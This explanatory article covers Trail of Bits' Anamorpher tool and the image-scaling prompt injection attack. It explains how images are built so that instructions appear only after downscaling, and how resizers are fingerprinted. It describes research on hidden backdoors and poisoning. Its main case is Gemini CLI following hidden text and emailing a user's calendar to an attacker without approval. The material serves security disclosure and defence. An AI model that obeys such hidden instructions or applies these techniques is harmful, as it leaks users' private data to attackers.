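# Anamorpher and the image-scaling prompt injection attack disclosed by Trail of Bits

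## Image scaling and prompt injection before August 2025

Anamorpher is an open-source program that makes images that look different when software shrinks them. Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain of the security firm Trail of Bits released it on 21 August 2025 and explained the attack behind it in a post on the firm's blog, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. They showed that an image could look harmless to the person who uploaded it but contain written instructions in the smaller copy that an AI model received. In their main demonstration, Gemini CLI, the command-line program for Google's Gemini models, followed such instructions and emailed a user's calendar data to an attacker.

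The attack combined two older findings. Researchers had known since 2017 that shrinking an image could change what it shows, and since 2023 that chatbots that accept images may follow instructions written in them.

### Why vision systems shrink images

Downscaling means making an image smaller by computing each new pixel from one or more pixels of the original. The neural networks that dominated image recognition in the 2010s depended on it because each accepted only one size of input. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, found that all nine well-known models they examined had a fixed input size. The smallest was 32 × 32 pixels, for LeNet-5, an early model for recognizing handwritten digits. Several of the most popular models took 224 × 224 pixels, or about 50,000 in total, while a phone photograph has millions.

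A fixed input size keeps a network simple and its training manageable. Developers who reuse an existing trained model also have to use its input size. NVIDIA's sample models for self-driving cars took images of 200 × 66 pixels, and none of the cameras that NVIDIA recommended for them produced that format. Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, the frameworks people used to build such systems, resized images in their own loading code, so a developer could ship a product without calling a scaling function.

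Interpolation computes each pixel of a resized image from pixels in the original. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies a single original pixel, bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of a few pixels around the sampling point, and bicubic interpolation uses a block of sixteen. When these methods shrink an image by a large factor, most of the original pixels can have little or no effect on the result. An attacker can therefore control the smaller image by changing only the pixels that affect it, which barely alters the original.

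### The sheep and the wolf

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) first demonstrated an image-scaling attack in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. They gave a 672 × 224 pixel picture of sheep to a sample classifier included with Caffe. The program shrank the picture to 224 × 224, which turned it into a picture of a wolf, and the classifier labelled it "White Wolf". A second sheep picture turned into a lynx. The group was still developing software to automate the process.

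The 2019 paper, which shares two authors with the first, supplied that software. The attacker picks two images, an innocent one for people and a hidden one for the machine. The program then searches for the smallest change to the innocent image that makes its shrunken copy match the hidden one. In the tests, no pixel of that copy could differ from the hidden image by more than 1% of the brightness range. In a looser form of the attack, the attacker specifies only the hidden image and uses whatever large image differs from it most.

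Security researchers already knew about adversarial examples, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels to push a classifier towards a wrong answer. A scaling attack instead takes effect when the image is shrunk, before it reaches the model. In the wolf example, the model made no mistake, since the image it received did show a wolf. A network hardened against adversarial examples would therefore be no safer from a scaling attack, and one attack image can work against many different models if they shrink images in the same way.

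Xiao and colleagues tested the scaling functions available in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, most of which came from the image libraries OpenCV and Pillow and from TensorFlow's own image module. The attack succeeded against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three frameworks, including every default, even though the 2017 paper had recommended bicubic interpolation as more robust. The researchers did not confirm a successful attack on two less common methods, area and Lanczos scaling, but they warned readers not to assume that these were safe.

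*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) was slightly more favourable to some libraries' defaults. It lists TensorFlow and OpenCV as vulnerable by default and Pillow as harder to attack. It rates scikit-image better because that library applied anti-aliasing by default, averaging over a wider area so that fine detail could not turn into a false pattern. The 2019 results give one verdict for all the packages TensorFlow could use, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the library mattered as much as the named scaling rule.

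Commercial services were harder to test because Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent disclosed neither the input size nor the scaling rule. Xiao and colleagues worked these out by experiment. Each of their test images contained four small hidden pictures (a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat), and each picture would become recognisable only under one combination of size and rule. The label the service returned therefore revealed which combination it used. They covered 100 sizes, two libraries and three rules with 150 test images, and the search took minutes. Trail of Bits later used different test patterns to work out the same details for AI products.

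Using these settings, the researchers hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs from the internet, none of which showed sheep or anything similar. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for all 935. Azure returned captions and tags instead of a class, so its results are harder to compare, but it tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The researchers reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on fixes when the paper appeared. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions.

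The attack needs an original image much larger than the scaled copy, or there are too few spare pixels to hide the change. Hiding a black picture in a white one leaves visible specks. Cropping or blurring before the scaling step can also spoil the effect unless the attacker knows about it and compensates. The attack is still not difficult to mount. Students at University College London reproduced it as coursework without consulting the original code, as one of them recounts in *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* on Bentham's Gaze.

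### Backdoors and poisoned training data

*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) extended scaling attacks from fooling finished classifiers to poisoning, which means tampering with the data from which a model learns. One possible result is a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until an input contains a certain trigger and then give the answer the attacker chose. Without a scaling attack, anyone who looks through the training images might see the trigger. A scaling attack hides it until the training software shrinks the image.

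Their trigger was a black square in the lower-left corner of small photographs from a standard test collection. When they altered 5% of the training images, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the square with a scaling attack did not lower the success rate. They also tried a subtler form of poisoning, in which the attacker blends a faint dog into many pictures of cats, all correctly labelled "cat", until the model classifies that particular dog as a cat. The scaling attack hid the dog so well that a reviewer comparing pictures with labels would find nothing wrong, though the poisoning succeeded slightly less often.

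They then tried the two detection methods from the 2019 paper, which compare an image with a copy that has been shrunk and enlarged again. Neither reliably found the hidden squares, because such a small change hardly affects the whole picture. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* is therefore much too optimistic about small patches when it calls the attacks "trivial to detect" once people know of them, though that description may be fair when the whole picture changes from a sheep to a wolf.

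Other papers applied the idea to specific tasks. *Decamouflage* (2020) describes a backdoor in face recognition. The poisoned images look like an administrator's face and are labeled with the administrator's name, so whoever assembles the data has no reason to reject them. *TransCAB* (2022) extends the method to models that locate objects in a scene.

The most physical test was in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022). A poisoned image might show a road bending right, with its lanes correctly annotated. After downscaling, the image showed a road bending left with two traffic cones beside it, but the annotation still described a right turn. Four lane-detection models trained on such data worked normally on clean roads. When the cones appeared, the predicted direction was off by 21 to 35 degrees on average, compared with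 roughly 1 to 4 degrees for untampered models. An unmanned ground vehicle running a compromised model mistook a right turn for a left one and hit roadside trees. The attacker did not need to know which scaling rule the victim used, because they could put poisoned images for several rules in the same training set.

All of this was laboratory work. Xiao and colleagues said in 2019 that they had no evidence of anyone poisoning public datasets this way, and the later papers describe their own experiments.

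By 2025 the scaling attack looked somewhat dated. Trail of Bits describes the attack's earlier targets as mainly older vision systems that enforced a fixed image size, a constraint it calls less common in newer designs. *Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) presented one such newer design, Google DeepMind's NaViT, as a break with the "ubiquitous" practice of resizing every image to one resolution. NaViT treats an image as a variable-length sequence of patches, so it can take images of different sizes and shapes without resizing them. Because the attack relies on shrinking the image, it appears not to work when the model does not require that step.

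Some research continued, however. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, still considered scaling a ubiquitous step and detection an open problem. Even when a model is flexible about image size, the product around it may shrink large images because they cost more to process and services set limits. The shrinking had moved from the model's design into the surrounding software, where users were no more likely to see it. OpenAI's developer documentation in 2026 still lists resizing rules that depend on the model and the level of detail requested.

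### Text in pictures as instructions

The second line of work concerns prompt injection, which exploits a weakness of language models. An application built on a language model usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside material, such as a web page or an email, into a single input. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in the outside material, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, described models as gullible. He wrote that a model is useful because it follows the instructions in its input, and that telling good instructions from bad ones was an intractable problem at the time. Developers mark which part of the input came from whom, but Willison (2026) reports work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models gave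 more weight to the style of a passage than to those markings.

A multimodal model accepts images or sound as well as text, so an attacker can put instructions in those inputs too. Willison, a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, collected three early cases involving GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. In the simplest, black text on a white image instructed the model to greet the user and not describe the image. When the user asked for a description, the model replied "Hello". Riley Goodside then used off-white text on a white background, so the image looked blank to a person, but the model followed the text and mentioned a sale at a cosmetics shop. In the third case, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a cartoon robot whose speech bubbles instructed the model to put a summary of the conversation into a web address and display an image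 from there. Loading that image sent the summary to Rehberger's server.

There were also more technical ways to hide an instruction. *Abusing Images and Sounds* (2023) describes small changes to a picture or recording that made two open-source models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, follow an injected instruction while still answering questions about the content correctly. These are adversarial examples aimed at chatbots, and designing them usually requires access to the model, which readable text does not. Lukas Aichberger, who led a study of images altered to control AI agents, told Scientific American that his team needed access to the language model inside the agent to design the attack.

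*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested whether models that can read instructions in an image also follow them. The experimenters wrote instructions on a photograph of a tiger and asked a range of models what the picture showed. All the models could report the text when asked about it, but only the larger ones, including LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4, followed the instructions. The ability to follow instructions, which makes a model more useful, also made it vulnerable in this test. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) found a more complicated relationship between size and vulnerability. In that study, models followed instructions inside images even when the text prompt included an instruction to ignore them. A single word placed in the picture had little effect on tasks where a full instruction often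 succeeded.

### Tool calls and data leaks

Instructions hidden in an image can do more harm when the model that follows them can use tools. A language model only produces output, but that output can include a tool call, a request to run an outside function such as reading a calendar or sending an email. The application around the model runs the function and passes back the result. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting the two. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the server came from Zapier, a service that links online applications, and it gave the model access to the user's calendar and to email.

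With such tools in place, a misread image can lead to data exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone not entitled to it. For example, the hidden text contains an instruction to send out the user's calendar, and the model issues one tool call to read the calendar and another to email its contents. Each call may be legitimate in form, and nothing in the request itself shows whether the instruction came from the user or the image, so it matters a great deal whether the application asks a person before it acts.

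Willison points to the combination of private data, hostile content and a channel to the outside. Even without an obvious outgoing tool like email, a tool that only fetches web pages can supply the last two, because every request discloses the address it asks for. In a case he described in July 2026, Ayush Paul built a website that got Anthropic's Claude to spell out the user's name by following a link for each letter. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

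Data leaks through images and invisible instructions both predated August 2025. Rehberger had leaked data through an image almost two years earlier, using text that anyone could read. Morozova and Hussain changed the content of the hidden image. Older scaling attacks hid a false object, such as a wolf or a traffic cone, to make a classifier mislabel the image or to corrupt a model. Morozova and Hussain instead hid written instructions for an agent with tools. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) also draws this distinction. The possible harm was no longer limited to errors about what was in the picture, because the instructions could call for any action the agent's tools could perform.

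## How an image hides text that appears only after downscaling

Shrinking an image can turn a mostly light row of pixels black. For example, a row of eight greyscale pixels might have the brightness values 0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200, where 0 is black and 255 is white. A nearest-neighbour program that shrinks the row to two pixels by keeping the first of every four returns 0 and 0. A program that averages each group of four returns 150 and 150. The six light pixels don't affect the nearest-neighbour result, so an attacker could give them any values.

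Nearest-neighbour scaling that shrinks an image fourfold in both height and width keeps one pixel in every 16, so an attacker can leave the other 15 unchanged.

The effect is a case of aliasing. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a signal can be reliably reconstructed from samples only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. The row above repeats every four pixels, and the program takes one sample every four pixels, which is half the required rate. Each sample lands on the dark pixel, so the result is the same as for an all-black row. Trail of Bits compares this to grabbing at a patterned ribbon as it runs past. If the grabs are too infrequent, the reconstructed pattern differs from the one on the ribbon.

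Aliasing usually happens by accident. MIT CSAIL's textbook chapter *Resampling* gives the example of a brick wall or striped shirt that shows wide false bands when a program shrinks the photograph. Anti-aliasing would average out such detail, so an attacker relies on software that doesn't use anti-aliasing.

### Bilinear and bicubic weights

Bilinear and bicubic interpolation do average, but often over too small an area. Both use a kernel, a set of weights that depend on each pixel's distance from the sampling point. The bilinear kernel is a triangle that falls to zero one pixel away from that point. The bicubic kernel is a curve that reaches two pixels in each direction and dips below zero in its outer part, which sharpens edges slightly. For a pixel at distance s, the bicubic weight is

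(a + 2)s³ − (a + 3)s² + 1, for s up to 1

as³ − 5as² + 8as − 4a, for s between 1 and 2

and zero beyond that. The coefficient a differs between libraries. A table in Qiita's *バイキュービック補間入門(その2)* (2025), a Japanese introduction to bicubic interpolation, lists −0.75 for OpenCV's resizing function and −0.5 for Pillow's. OpenCV's source code, as Code Browser displays it, sets the same −0.75 in its cubic interpolation routine for warping images.

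When OpenCV shrinks an image fourfold, each sampling point falls midway between the second and third pixels of a group of four. The four lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 pixels from that point, and their weights are −0.094, 0.594, 0.594 and −0.094, which add up to 1. In two dimensions, the program multiplies the horizontal weight by the vertical one, so each of the four central pixels in a 4 × 4 block has a weight of about 0.35, or 1.41 for the four together. The other twelve pixels have a combined weight of −0.41, and brightening most of them makes the output darker.

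Suppose the block is black and an attacker raises the brightness of the four central pixels to 60. The output pixel has a brightness of about 85, although the block's average is only 15. A person viewing the full-size image from a normal distance sees something closer to the average, a faint speckle on black.

The table uses the same arithmetic to compare the changes each method requires to turn a black block into an output pixel of brightness 85 at a fourfold reduction. The bilinear and bicubic rows assume no anti-aliasing.

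| Method | Pixels raised, out of 16 | New brightness of each | Average over the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 85 | 21 |
| Bicubic (a = −0.75) | 4 | 60 | 15 |
| Plain averaging | 16 | 85 | 85 |

With plain averaging there is nothing to gain from choosing pixels cleverly, because the block must be as bright on average as the output.

Larger reductions make the attack easier. At an eightfold reduction without anti-aliasing, the bicubic kernel is still four pixels wide, so the program ignores 48 of the 64 pixels in each block. Raising the same four central pixels to 60 still produces an output value of 85, and the block's average drops below 4.

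At some reduction ratios, the resizing methods all give the same result. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, worked out the weights for odd whole-number ratios, where the sampling point falls exactly on a pixel. That pixel gets a weight of 1 and every other pixel gets 0, whether the method is bilinear, bicubic or Lanczos. At a fivefold reduction, all of them copy one pixel in 25, as nearest neighbour does. Bicubic therefore offers no more protection than nearest neighbour at these ratios unless the library also widens the kernel.

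Parmar and colleagues were investigating why researchers got inconsistent scores for image generators, not studying attacks, and they found part of the answer in careless resizing. In one test, they shrank a 200 × 200 picture of concentric circles to 40 × 40. Simple sampling produced a grid of circles that the original did not contain, and the fixed-width kernels also produced heavy aliasing. Pillow's smoother methods kept the central circles and turned the fine outer rings plain grey.

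### Kernel width and scaling ratio

In 2020, Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, set out the general cause. Two numbers matter. The scaling ratio β is the original width divided by the new width, and it determines how far the kernel moves between one output pixel and the next. The kernel width σ is the number of original pixels that the kernel covers along one axis. If the step is longer than the kernel, the program skips the pixels in between. For equal scaling in both directions, the share of pixels that can affect the result is at most

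r ≤ σ² / β²

This gives a share of influential pixels of 1/16 for nearest neighbour at a fourfold reduction and 16/64 for bicubic at an eightfold one, as in the examples above. The attacker usually cannot change σ, which the software sets, but can increase β by uploading a larger image. Doubling the image's width and height cuts the share to a quarter of its previous value.

Quiring and colleagues then read the source code of OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed kernel widths of 1, 2 and 4 pixels for nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Pillow also used a width of 1 for nearest neighbour, but its bilinear and bicubic kernels were 2β and 4β wide, so they grew with the reduction and always covered every pixel. Area scaling, which takes a plain average, had a width of β in all three libraries. The researchers looked at versions from around 2019, and a product's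 defaults may have changed since.

When the black block with its four central pixels at 60 repeats across a wide area, OpenCV's bicubic method returns 85 everywhere. Pillow's kernel, which spans 16 pixels along each axis at this ratio, returns 15, the true average.

The MIT chapter suggests why widely used libraries leave the kernel narrow. A fixed-width kernel is correct for enlarging an image, where the original pixels are already close enough together, but for shrinking, the kernel has to widen in proportion to the downscaling ratio. When a library uses the enlarging version for both jobs, the output still looks like an image, so the fault is easy to miss. Narrow kernels are also faster because they read fewer pixels.

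The formula for r counts pixels equally, regardless of their weights. At a fourfold reduction, a four-pixel kernel covers the entire image, and Quiring and colleagues show an example at these settings in which the attacker has to alter every pixel and the hidden cat becomes plainly visible. In the bicubic example above, however, altering four pixels out of 16 was enough, partly because bicubic weights are so uneven. The target also matters, because text only needs enough contrast for a model to read it, while a photograph of a cat needs the right shade at every point.

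The required ratio also depends on how closely people look. Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what they saw in attack images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow, and the participants missed most of the hidden pictures when the ratio was above 5. Those images were photographs hidden in other photographs, so the threshold for text on a dark background could well be lower.

### Finding the smallest change

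An attacker who wants to hide a whole picture has to choose values for thousands or millions of pixels at once. Xiao and colleagues had stated this as an optimisation problem in 2019, and Quiring and colleagues write it compactly. Let S be the innocent source image, T the small target image and Δ the change to the source. The attacker looks for the Δ that solves

minimise ‖Δ‖₂²

subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

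The first line is the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, so a small value means the altered image still resembles the source. The second line requires every pixel of the downscaled result to be within a tolerance ε of the target. Every pixel of the altered image must also stay between 0 and 255.

The problem is tractable because these scaling methods are linear. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of source pixels, so scaling amounts to multiplying the image by two fixed matrices:

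scale(S + Δ) = L · (S + Δ) · R

L shrinks the height and R shrinks the width. Both depend only on the scaling method and the two image sizes, so an attacker can compute them once and reuse them for any picture with the same sizes. Standard quadratic programming software, which handles squared objectives with linear limits, can then find the solution.

OpenCV and Pillow shrink an image horizontally, then vertically. The attack reverses these steps. It first finds a narrow, full-height image that shrinks vertically to the target. Then it finds a full-size image that shrinks horizontally to that intermediate one. At each stage, the program can handle each column or row and each colour channel separately, so it solves many small problems instead of one large one.

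If no pixel hits the limits of 0 or 255, setting a single output pixel with the smallest squared change means altering each source pixel in proportion to its weight. In the fourfold bicubic example, each central pixel changes about six times as much as a pixel at the side of the block, and in the opposite direction. In a black area the side pixels cannot get any darker, so nearly all the change has to come from the central four.

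Sometimes no solution exists within a strict tolerance. Quiring and colleagues found that individual rows or columns could cause this, and they raised the tolerance, ε, step by step from 1 to as much as 50 until the solver succeeded. A looser tolerance gives a rougher hidden picture.

### How Anamorpher builds an image

Anamorpher is named after anamorphosis, the art of drawing distorted pictures that look right only from a particular viewpoint. Trail of Bits explains the tool's design using OpenCV's bicubic method as an example. The user starts with a decoy, the picture that people will see, which should have large dark areas. Anamorpher finds the pixels with the greatest weight in the downscaled result, which Trail of Bits calls high-importance pixels, and adjusts those in the dark areas. It chooses their new values by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, and pushes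 the downscaled result towards a red background.

The program leaves the areas that will become letters mostly unchanged, so they stay black. The hidden message appears as dark text on a background that turns red when the image shrinks. In the earlier example, the background blocks go from an average of 15 to an output of 85, while the letter blocks remain near 0, so the contrast between text and background becomes several times stronger than at full size.

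Trail of Bits does not explain why it chose red. One likely advantage is that the eye is less sensitive to red than to green. The usual brightness formulas weight red only about half as much as green, so a strong change in the red channel brightens a dark area relatively little.

The altered pixels are visible up close, and Morozova's outline for a live demonstration, AI Tinkerers' *Anamorpher*, includes zooming in on the finished image to show them. Hiding them depends on people viewing the image at an ordinary size and having no reason to inspect its dark areas.

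The attack differs for each interpolation method. Nearest neighbour has no weights to balance, so the attacker only has to give each sampled pixel its final colour. But the attacker must know exactly which pixels are sampled, since an error of one pixel can lose the whole message. Bilinear interpolation spreads the influence over more pixels and has no negative weights, so the output cannot be brighter than the brightest pixel that contributes to it. The attacker must then brighten the block more for the same result, as the table shows. This is consistent with Trail of Bits' comment that the dark-area technique is most effective on bicubic scaling and also works on certain implementations of bilinear.

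The program has a browser interface and a Python API, a set of functions that other Python programs can call. According to the README for Trail of Bits' *Anamorpher*, the interface lets users compare an image's effect across implementations from OpenCV, PyTorch, TensorFlow and Pillow. Users can also add their own downscaling function. A developer could use this to check whether a product's resizing code would reveal a hidden message, without sending anything to a live model. An attacker could use the same features to check whether an image is likely to work before sending it.

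### Why libraries differ and how testers tell them apart

Knowing that a system uses "bilinear" or "bicubic" scaling is not enough to predict its output. Libraries also differ in where they take samples. The specification for ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models, lists several conventions for its *Resize* operator. If the opening row, with its pixels numbered 0 to 7, is shrunk to two pixels using bilinear interpolation without anti-aliasing, the result depends on the convention. One convention samples at positions 0 and 4, so both output pixels are black. Another samples at 1.5 and 5.5, which lie between light pixels, so both are light. A third lines up the corners and samples at 0 and 7, which gives one black pixel and one light one.

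Nearest-neighbour implementations also differ. PyTorch offers two versions. According to the documentation for *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, one matches OpenCV's "buggy" algorithm and the other matches Pillow and scikit-image. On the opening row, the OpenCV-style version picks the dark pixels and the other picks light ones. The function also leaves anti-aliasing off by default for bilinear and bicubic scaling. With anti-aliasing on and the default alignment, its downscaled output matches Pillow's.

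The coefficient can also change between versions of a library. Qiita's table gives TensorFlow's cubic coefficient as −0.5 in version 1 and −0.75 from version 2 onwards, with some exceptions. Libraries also need a rule for the border of an image, where part of a bicubic kernel extends past the edge. Qiita's *Introduction to Bicubic Interpolation for Implementation Engineers* (2026) explains that OpenCV's resizing function fills the gap by repeating the outermost pixels.

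Fingerprinting identifies the software by the traces all these differences leave. Trail of Bits used geometric patterns instead of Xiao and colleagues' hidden animals, including checkerboards, concentric circles, horizontal and vertical bands, moiré patterns and slanted edges. A checkerboard of single pixels turns an even grey under a method that averages enough of them, but nearest neighbour at a fourfold reduction picks the same colour every time and returns solid black or white. Concentric circles that get finer towards the outside show how much detail the software removes before sampling, because false circles appear where it removes too little.

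A slanted edge helps distinguish the three methods. Nearest neighbour leaves jagged steps, while bilinear gives a softer transition. Bicubic's negative weights can add a thin bright or dark fringe along the edge, known as ringing. Patterns near the border show how the software fills in missing pixels. Trail of Bits reports that such tests were typically enough to identify both the method and the implementation, though it also lists better fingerprinting as future work.

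The README warns that not every image works against every implementation or setting of bicubic and bilinear scaling, and attributes this to differences in anti-aliasing, default parameters and optimisations. Further changes to the image can also interfere with the attack, since cropping by even one pixel shifts the sampling grid and compression can alter the few pixels that carry the message.

Even a correctly made image may not produce the same response each time. Trail of Bits advises users to run each example five times because AI systems are probabilistic. Resizing with fixed settings normally gives the same pixels on every run, so most of the variation presumably comes from the model. It may follow the revealed text on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Five runs are enough to show that an attack is possible but too few to measure its success rate precisely. An image that works may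 also stop working later, because the operator of a production system can change its scaling code at any time.

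## What was shown on Gemini and other products, and how vendors responded

In Trail of Bits' main demonstration, recorded on video, a user uploads an ordinary-looking image to Gemini CLI, which runs in a text terminal and offers no preview. The system shrinks the image for the model, and hidden text appears in the smaller copy. Gemini follows the text and, without asking the user for approval, calls tools on Zapier's MCP server that email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

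Zapier's server carries out the model's requests with the access the user has already given it, so the attacker does not need to steal a password or break into an account.

### The trust setting

Gemini CLI's settings list the user's MCP servers, and each entry can include a "trust" option. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which set this option to true. Gemini CLI therefore approved every call to Zapier's tools automatically, and the theft went unnoticed.

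Gemini CLI's trust setting is false by default, so the program asks the user before running an MCP server's tools, according to Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*. The user can allow the call once, always allow that tool, always allow every tool on that server, or cancel. The program's source history shows that confirmation already depended on the trust setting by 30 May 2025, almost three months before Trail of Bits published its post.

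Google also advises people to use the option "only for servers you completely control". Zapier's server doesn't really meet that condition, because Zapier runs it and customers only log in. The demonstration therefore worked on a default setup, but that default was Zapier's and went against Google's advice.

With Google's default, the user would have seen a request for approval before the first tool ran. That might well have stopped the attack, because someone who had just uploaded a picture would not expect a request to read a calendar. The default would not have helped a user who had earlier chosen to always allow Zapier's server. For this attack, that choice has the same effect as the trust setting, and someone who uses Zapier many times a day has good reason to make it.

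### Results on the other products

Trail of Bits reports successful scaling attacks on five other products or interfaces, but its post describes data theft only on Gemini CLI.

| Product | What it is | Result in Trail of Bits' post |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Google's command-line program for Gemini | Calendar data emailed to an attacker, shown on video |
| Vertex AI Studio | Google Cloud's web workspace for trying out models | Successful scaling attack, with an illustration |
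| Gemini's web interface | Google's chatbot in a browser | Successful scaling attack |
| Gemini's API, through llm | Google's interface for developers, reached through a separate command-line tool | Successful scaling attack |
| Google Assistant | Google's assistant, tested on an Android phone | Successful scaling attack |
| Genspark | An AI agent service from another company | Successful scaling attack, with an illustration |

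A successful scaling attack presumably means that the model read the hidden text and responded to it. The potential harm depends on the tools each product gives the model. Trail of Bits gives no success rate for any of the six products, so its results show that the attack is possible on each but not how reliable it is.

Trail of Bits (2025) later broadened its claims, writing in its September newsletter that it had exfiltrated data through Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark as well as Gemini CLI. In the abstract for its talk at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, the firm promised "unauthorized tool execution" across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark, which is a weaker claim because a tool can run without leaking data.

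These claims may rest on further tests or may be loose summaries of the original ones. Judging them requires knowing which tools each product had, what data left it and whether anyone approved the transfer. Trail of Bits gives those details only for the calendar demonstration, which makes it the best-supported case of data theft.

The attack also worked through the llm tool, which is not part of Gemini CLI, so the vulnerability cannot lie only in Gemini CLI's own code. Google's servers probably shrink the image after receiving it. If so, another program built on the same API could have the same vulnerability even if its own code never resizes an image.

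No OpenAI or Anthropic product appears on the list. Trail of Bits mentions their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, only as targets of other prompt injection attacks. Some of those attacks sent data out through overly broad lists of permitted web domains, and others bypassed confirmation by changing the agent's configuration. The firm writes that the scaling attack works "far beyond" the systems it documented but names no others. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* more cautiously lists the named products and "likely other products".

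### The preview in Vertex AI Studio

Trail of Bits considers the attack particularly effective in Vertex AI Studio, where the page displays the full-size image while the model receives a smaller copy. A user who checks the preview for suspicious text finds none, and so has more reason to trust the file.

A careful user of Gemini CLI can at least tell that the program has not shown what the model will see. The preview in Vertex AI Studio appears to show this but does not. Making the preview smaller would not necessarily fix the problem, because libraries shrink images differently. A browser's method may produce a clean thumbnail from an image that reveals text under Google's method. A useful preview would have to display the exact copy sent to the model.

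### Google's published position

Trail of Bits classes the work as a disclosure and lists it under Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark. Its post does not include the dates it contacted the vendors, so it is unclear how long any of them had to act before the firm released Anamorpher.

Google (2025) described several general defences against prompt injection in a blog post two months before Trail of Bits published, so the post is not a reply to this attack. One defence is to warn the user. If someone asks Gemini to summarize a file that contains malicious instructions and a defence catches them, Gemini can withhold the summary and show a yellow banner with a link to more information.

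To catch a scaling attack, such a defence would have to examine the image after downscaling. A filter that reads the original upload could miss the hidden text, as a person does, because the text becomes legible only when the image is downscaled.

Google Cloud warns customers that coding agents generally run with all the user's privileges and may mistake data for instructions. Its examples include malicious text that reaches an agent through an email, a calendar or a stored file. Text hidden in an image exploits the same weakness.

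Google's responses to other hidden attacks on Gemini have varied. The security company Tracebit found that Gemini CLI could run commands and send out data without showing those commands in its output. Tracebit reported the flaw on 27 June 2025, and Google fixed it on 25 July, according to SC Media. In its statement, Google stressed sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach, and said that users without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. Tracebit pointed out that Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default.

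Google refused to fix another flaw, ASCII smuggling, in which an attacker puts invisible text in an email and Gemini reads it when summarizing the message. Google called this social engineering (manipulation of the user) rather than a security flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*.

The calendar demonstration, like ASCII smuggling, depends on text that the model can read but the user cannot see, and it sends data out without the user's knowledge, as Tracebit's attack did. The important difference from Tracebit's case is that Gemini CLI was already set not to ask for approval. Google's two earlier decisions therefore do not settle how it would classify this attack.

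Sandboxing would probably not have prevented the theft either. A sandbox limits what Gemini CLI can do on the user's computer, but Zapier reaches the calendar and email account from its own server. Google tells sandbox users to allow the network connections their MCP servers need, and once they allow the connection to Zapier, the attack can proceed as before.

### Changes since August 2025

Zapier later changed its instructions for Gemini CLI and had users add its server with a single command, then log in. The command did not turn on the trust option, so Gemini CLI would by default ask before using Zapier's tools. Someone who followed these instructions would have to change that setting or choose to always allow the tools to reproduce the demonstration. Zapier did not date or explain the change on the page, so the demonstration may or may not have prompted it.

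On 19 May 2026, Google released Antigravity CLI, a terminal program for its newer agent platform, which has since replaced Gemini CLI for most individual users. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) presents the change as part of a move towards agents that work together, not as a security measure. People with free accounts or Google's AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions lost access to Gemini CLI through those plans on 18 June 2026. Customers with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions to Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding assistant, keep their access, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*.

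Zapier followed the move and, by 23 October 2026, had rewritten its Gemini CLI page to cover Antigravity instead. Most individual users can therefore no longer use the exact setup in the video. Trail of Bits ran its tests nine months before Antigravity CLI existed, so they provide little evidence of how safe the new program is.

These changes affect which program people use and whether it asks before acting, not how images are scaled. The hidden text could still reach the model if the servers shrink images as they did in 2025. Resizing also continues elsewhere, as OpenAI's published rules for its own models show. Such rules help developers predict the size of the image a model will receive. They could also save an attacker some of the work of fingerprinting, though the attacker would still need to know how the software computes each new pixel.

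### The dispute over severity

Reporters disagreed about how much the attack mattered. Gigarefurb's *Hackers can hide AI prompt injection attacks in resized images* describes it as a lot of work for a fairly small amount of personal data, because the attacker has to tailor both the method and the image to one AI system. BGR's *Security Researchers Hacked Google Calendar Using AI And Hidden Text In Images* says it is unlikely to become a mainstream attack, but treats it as serious because an earlier attack used infected calendar invitations to take control of a smart home. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* calls the approach specialized but says others could repeat it with Anamorpher.

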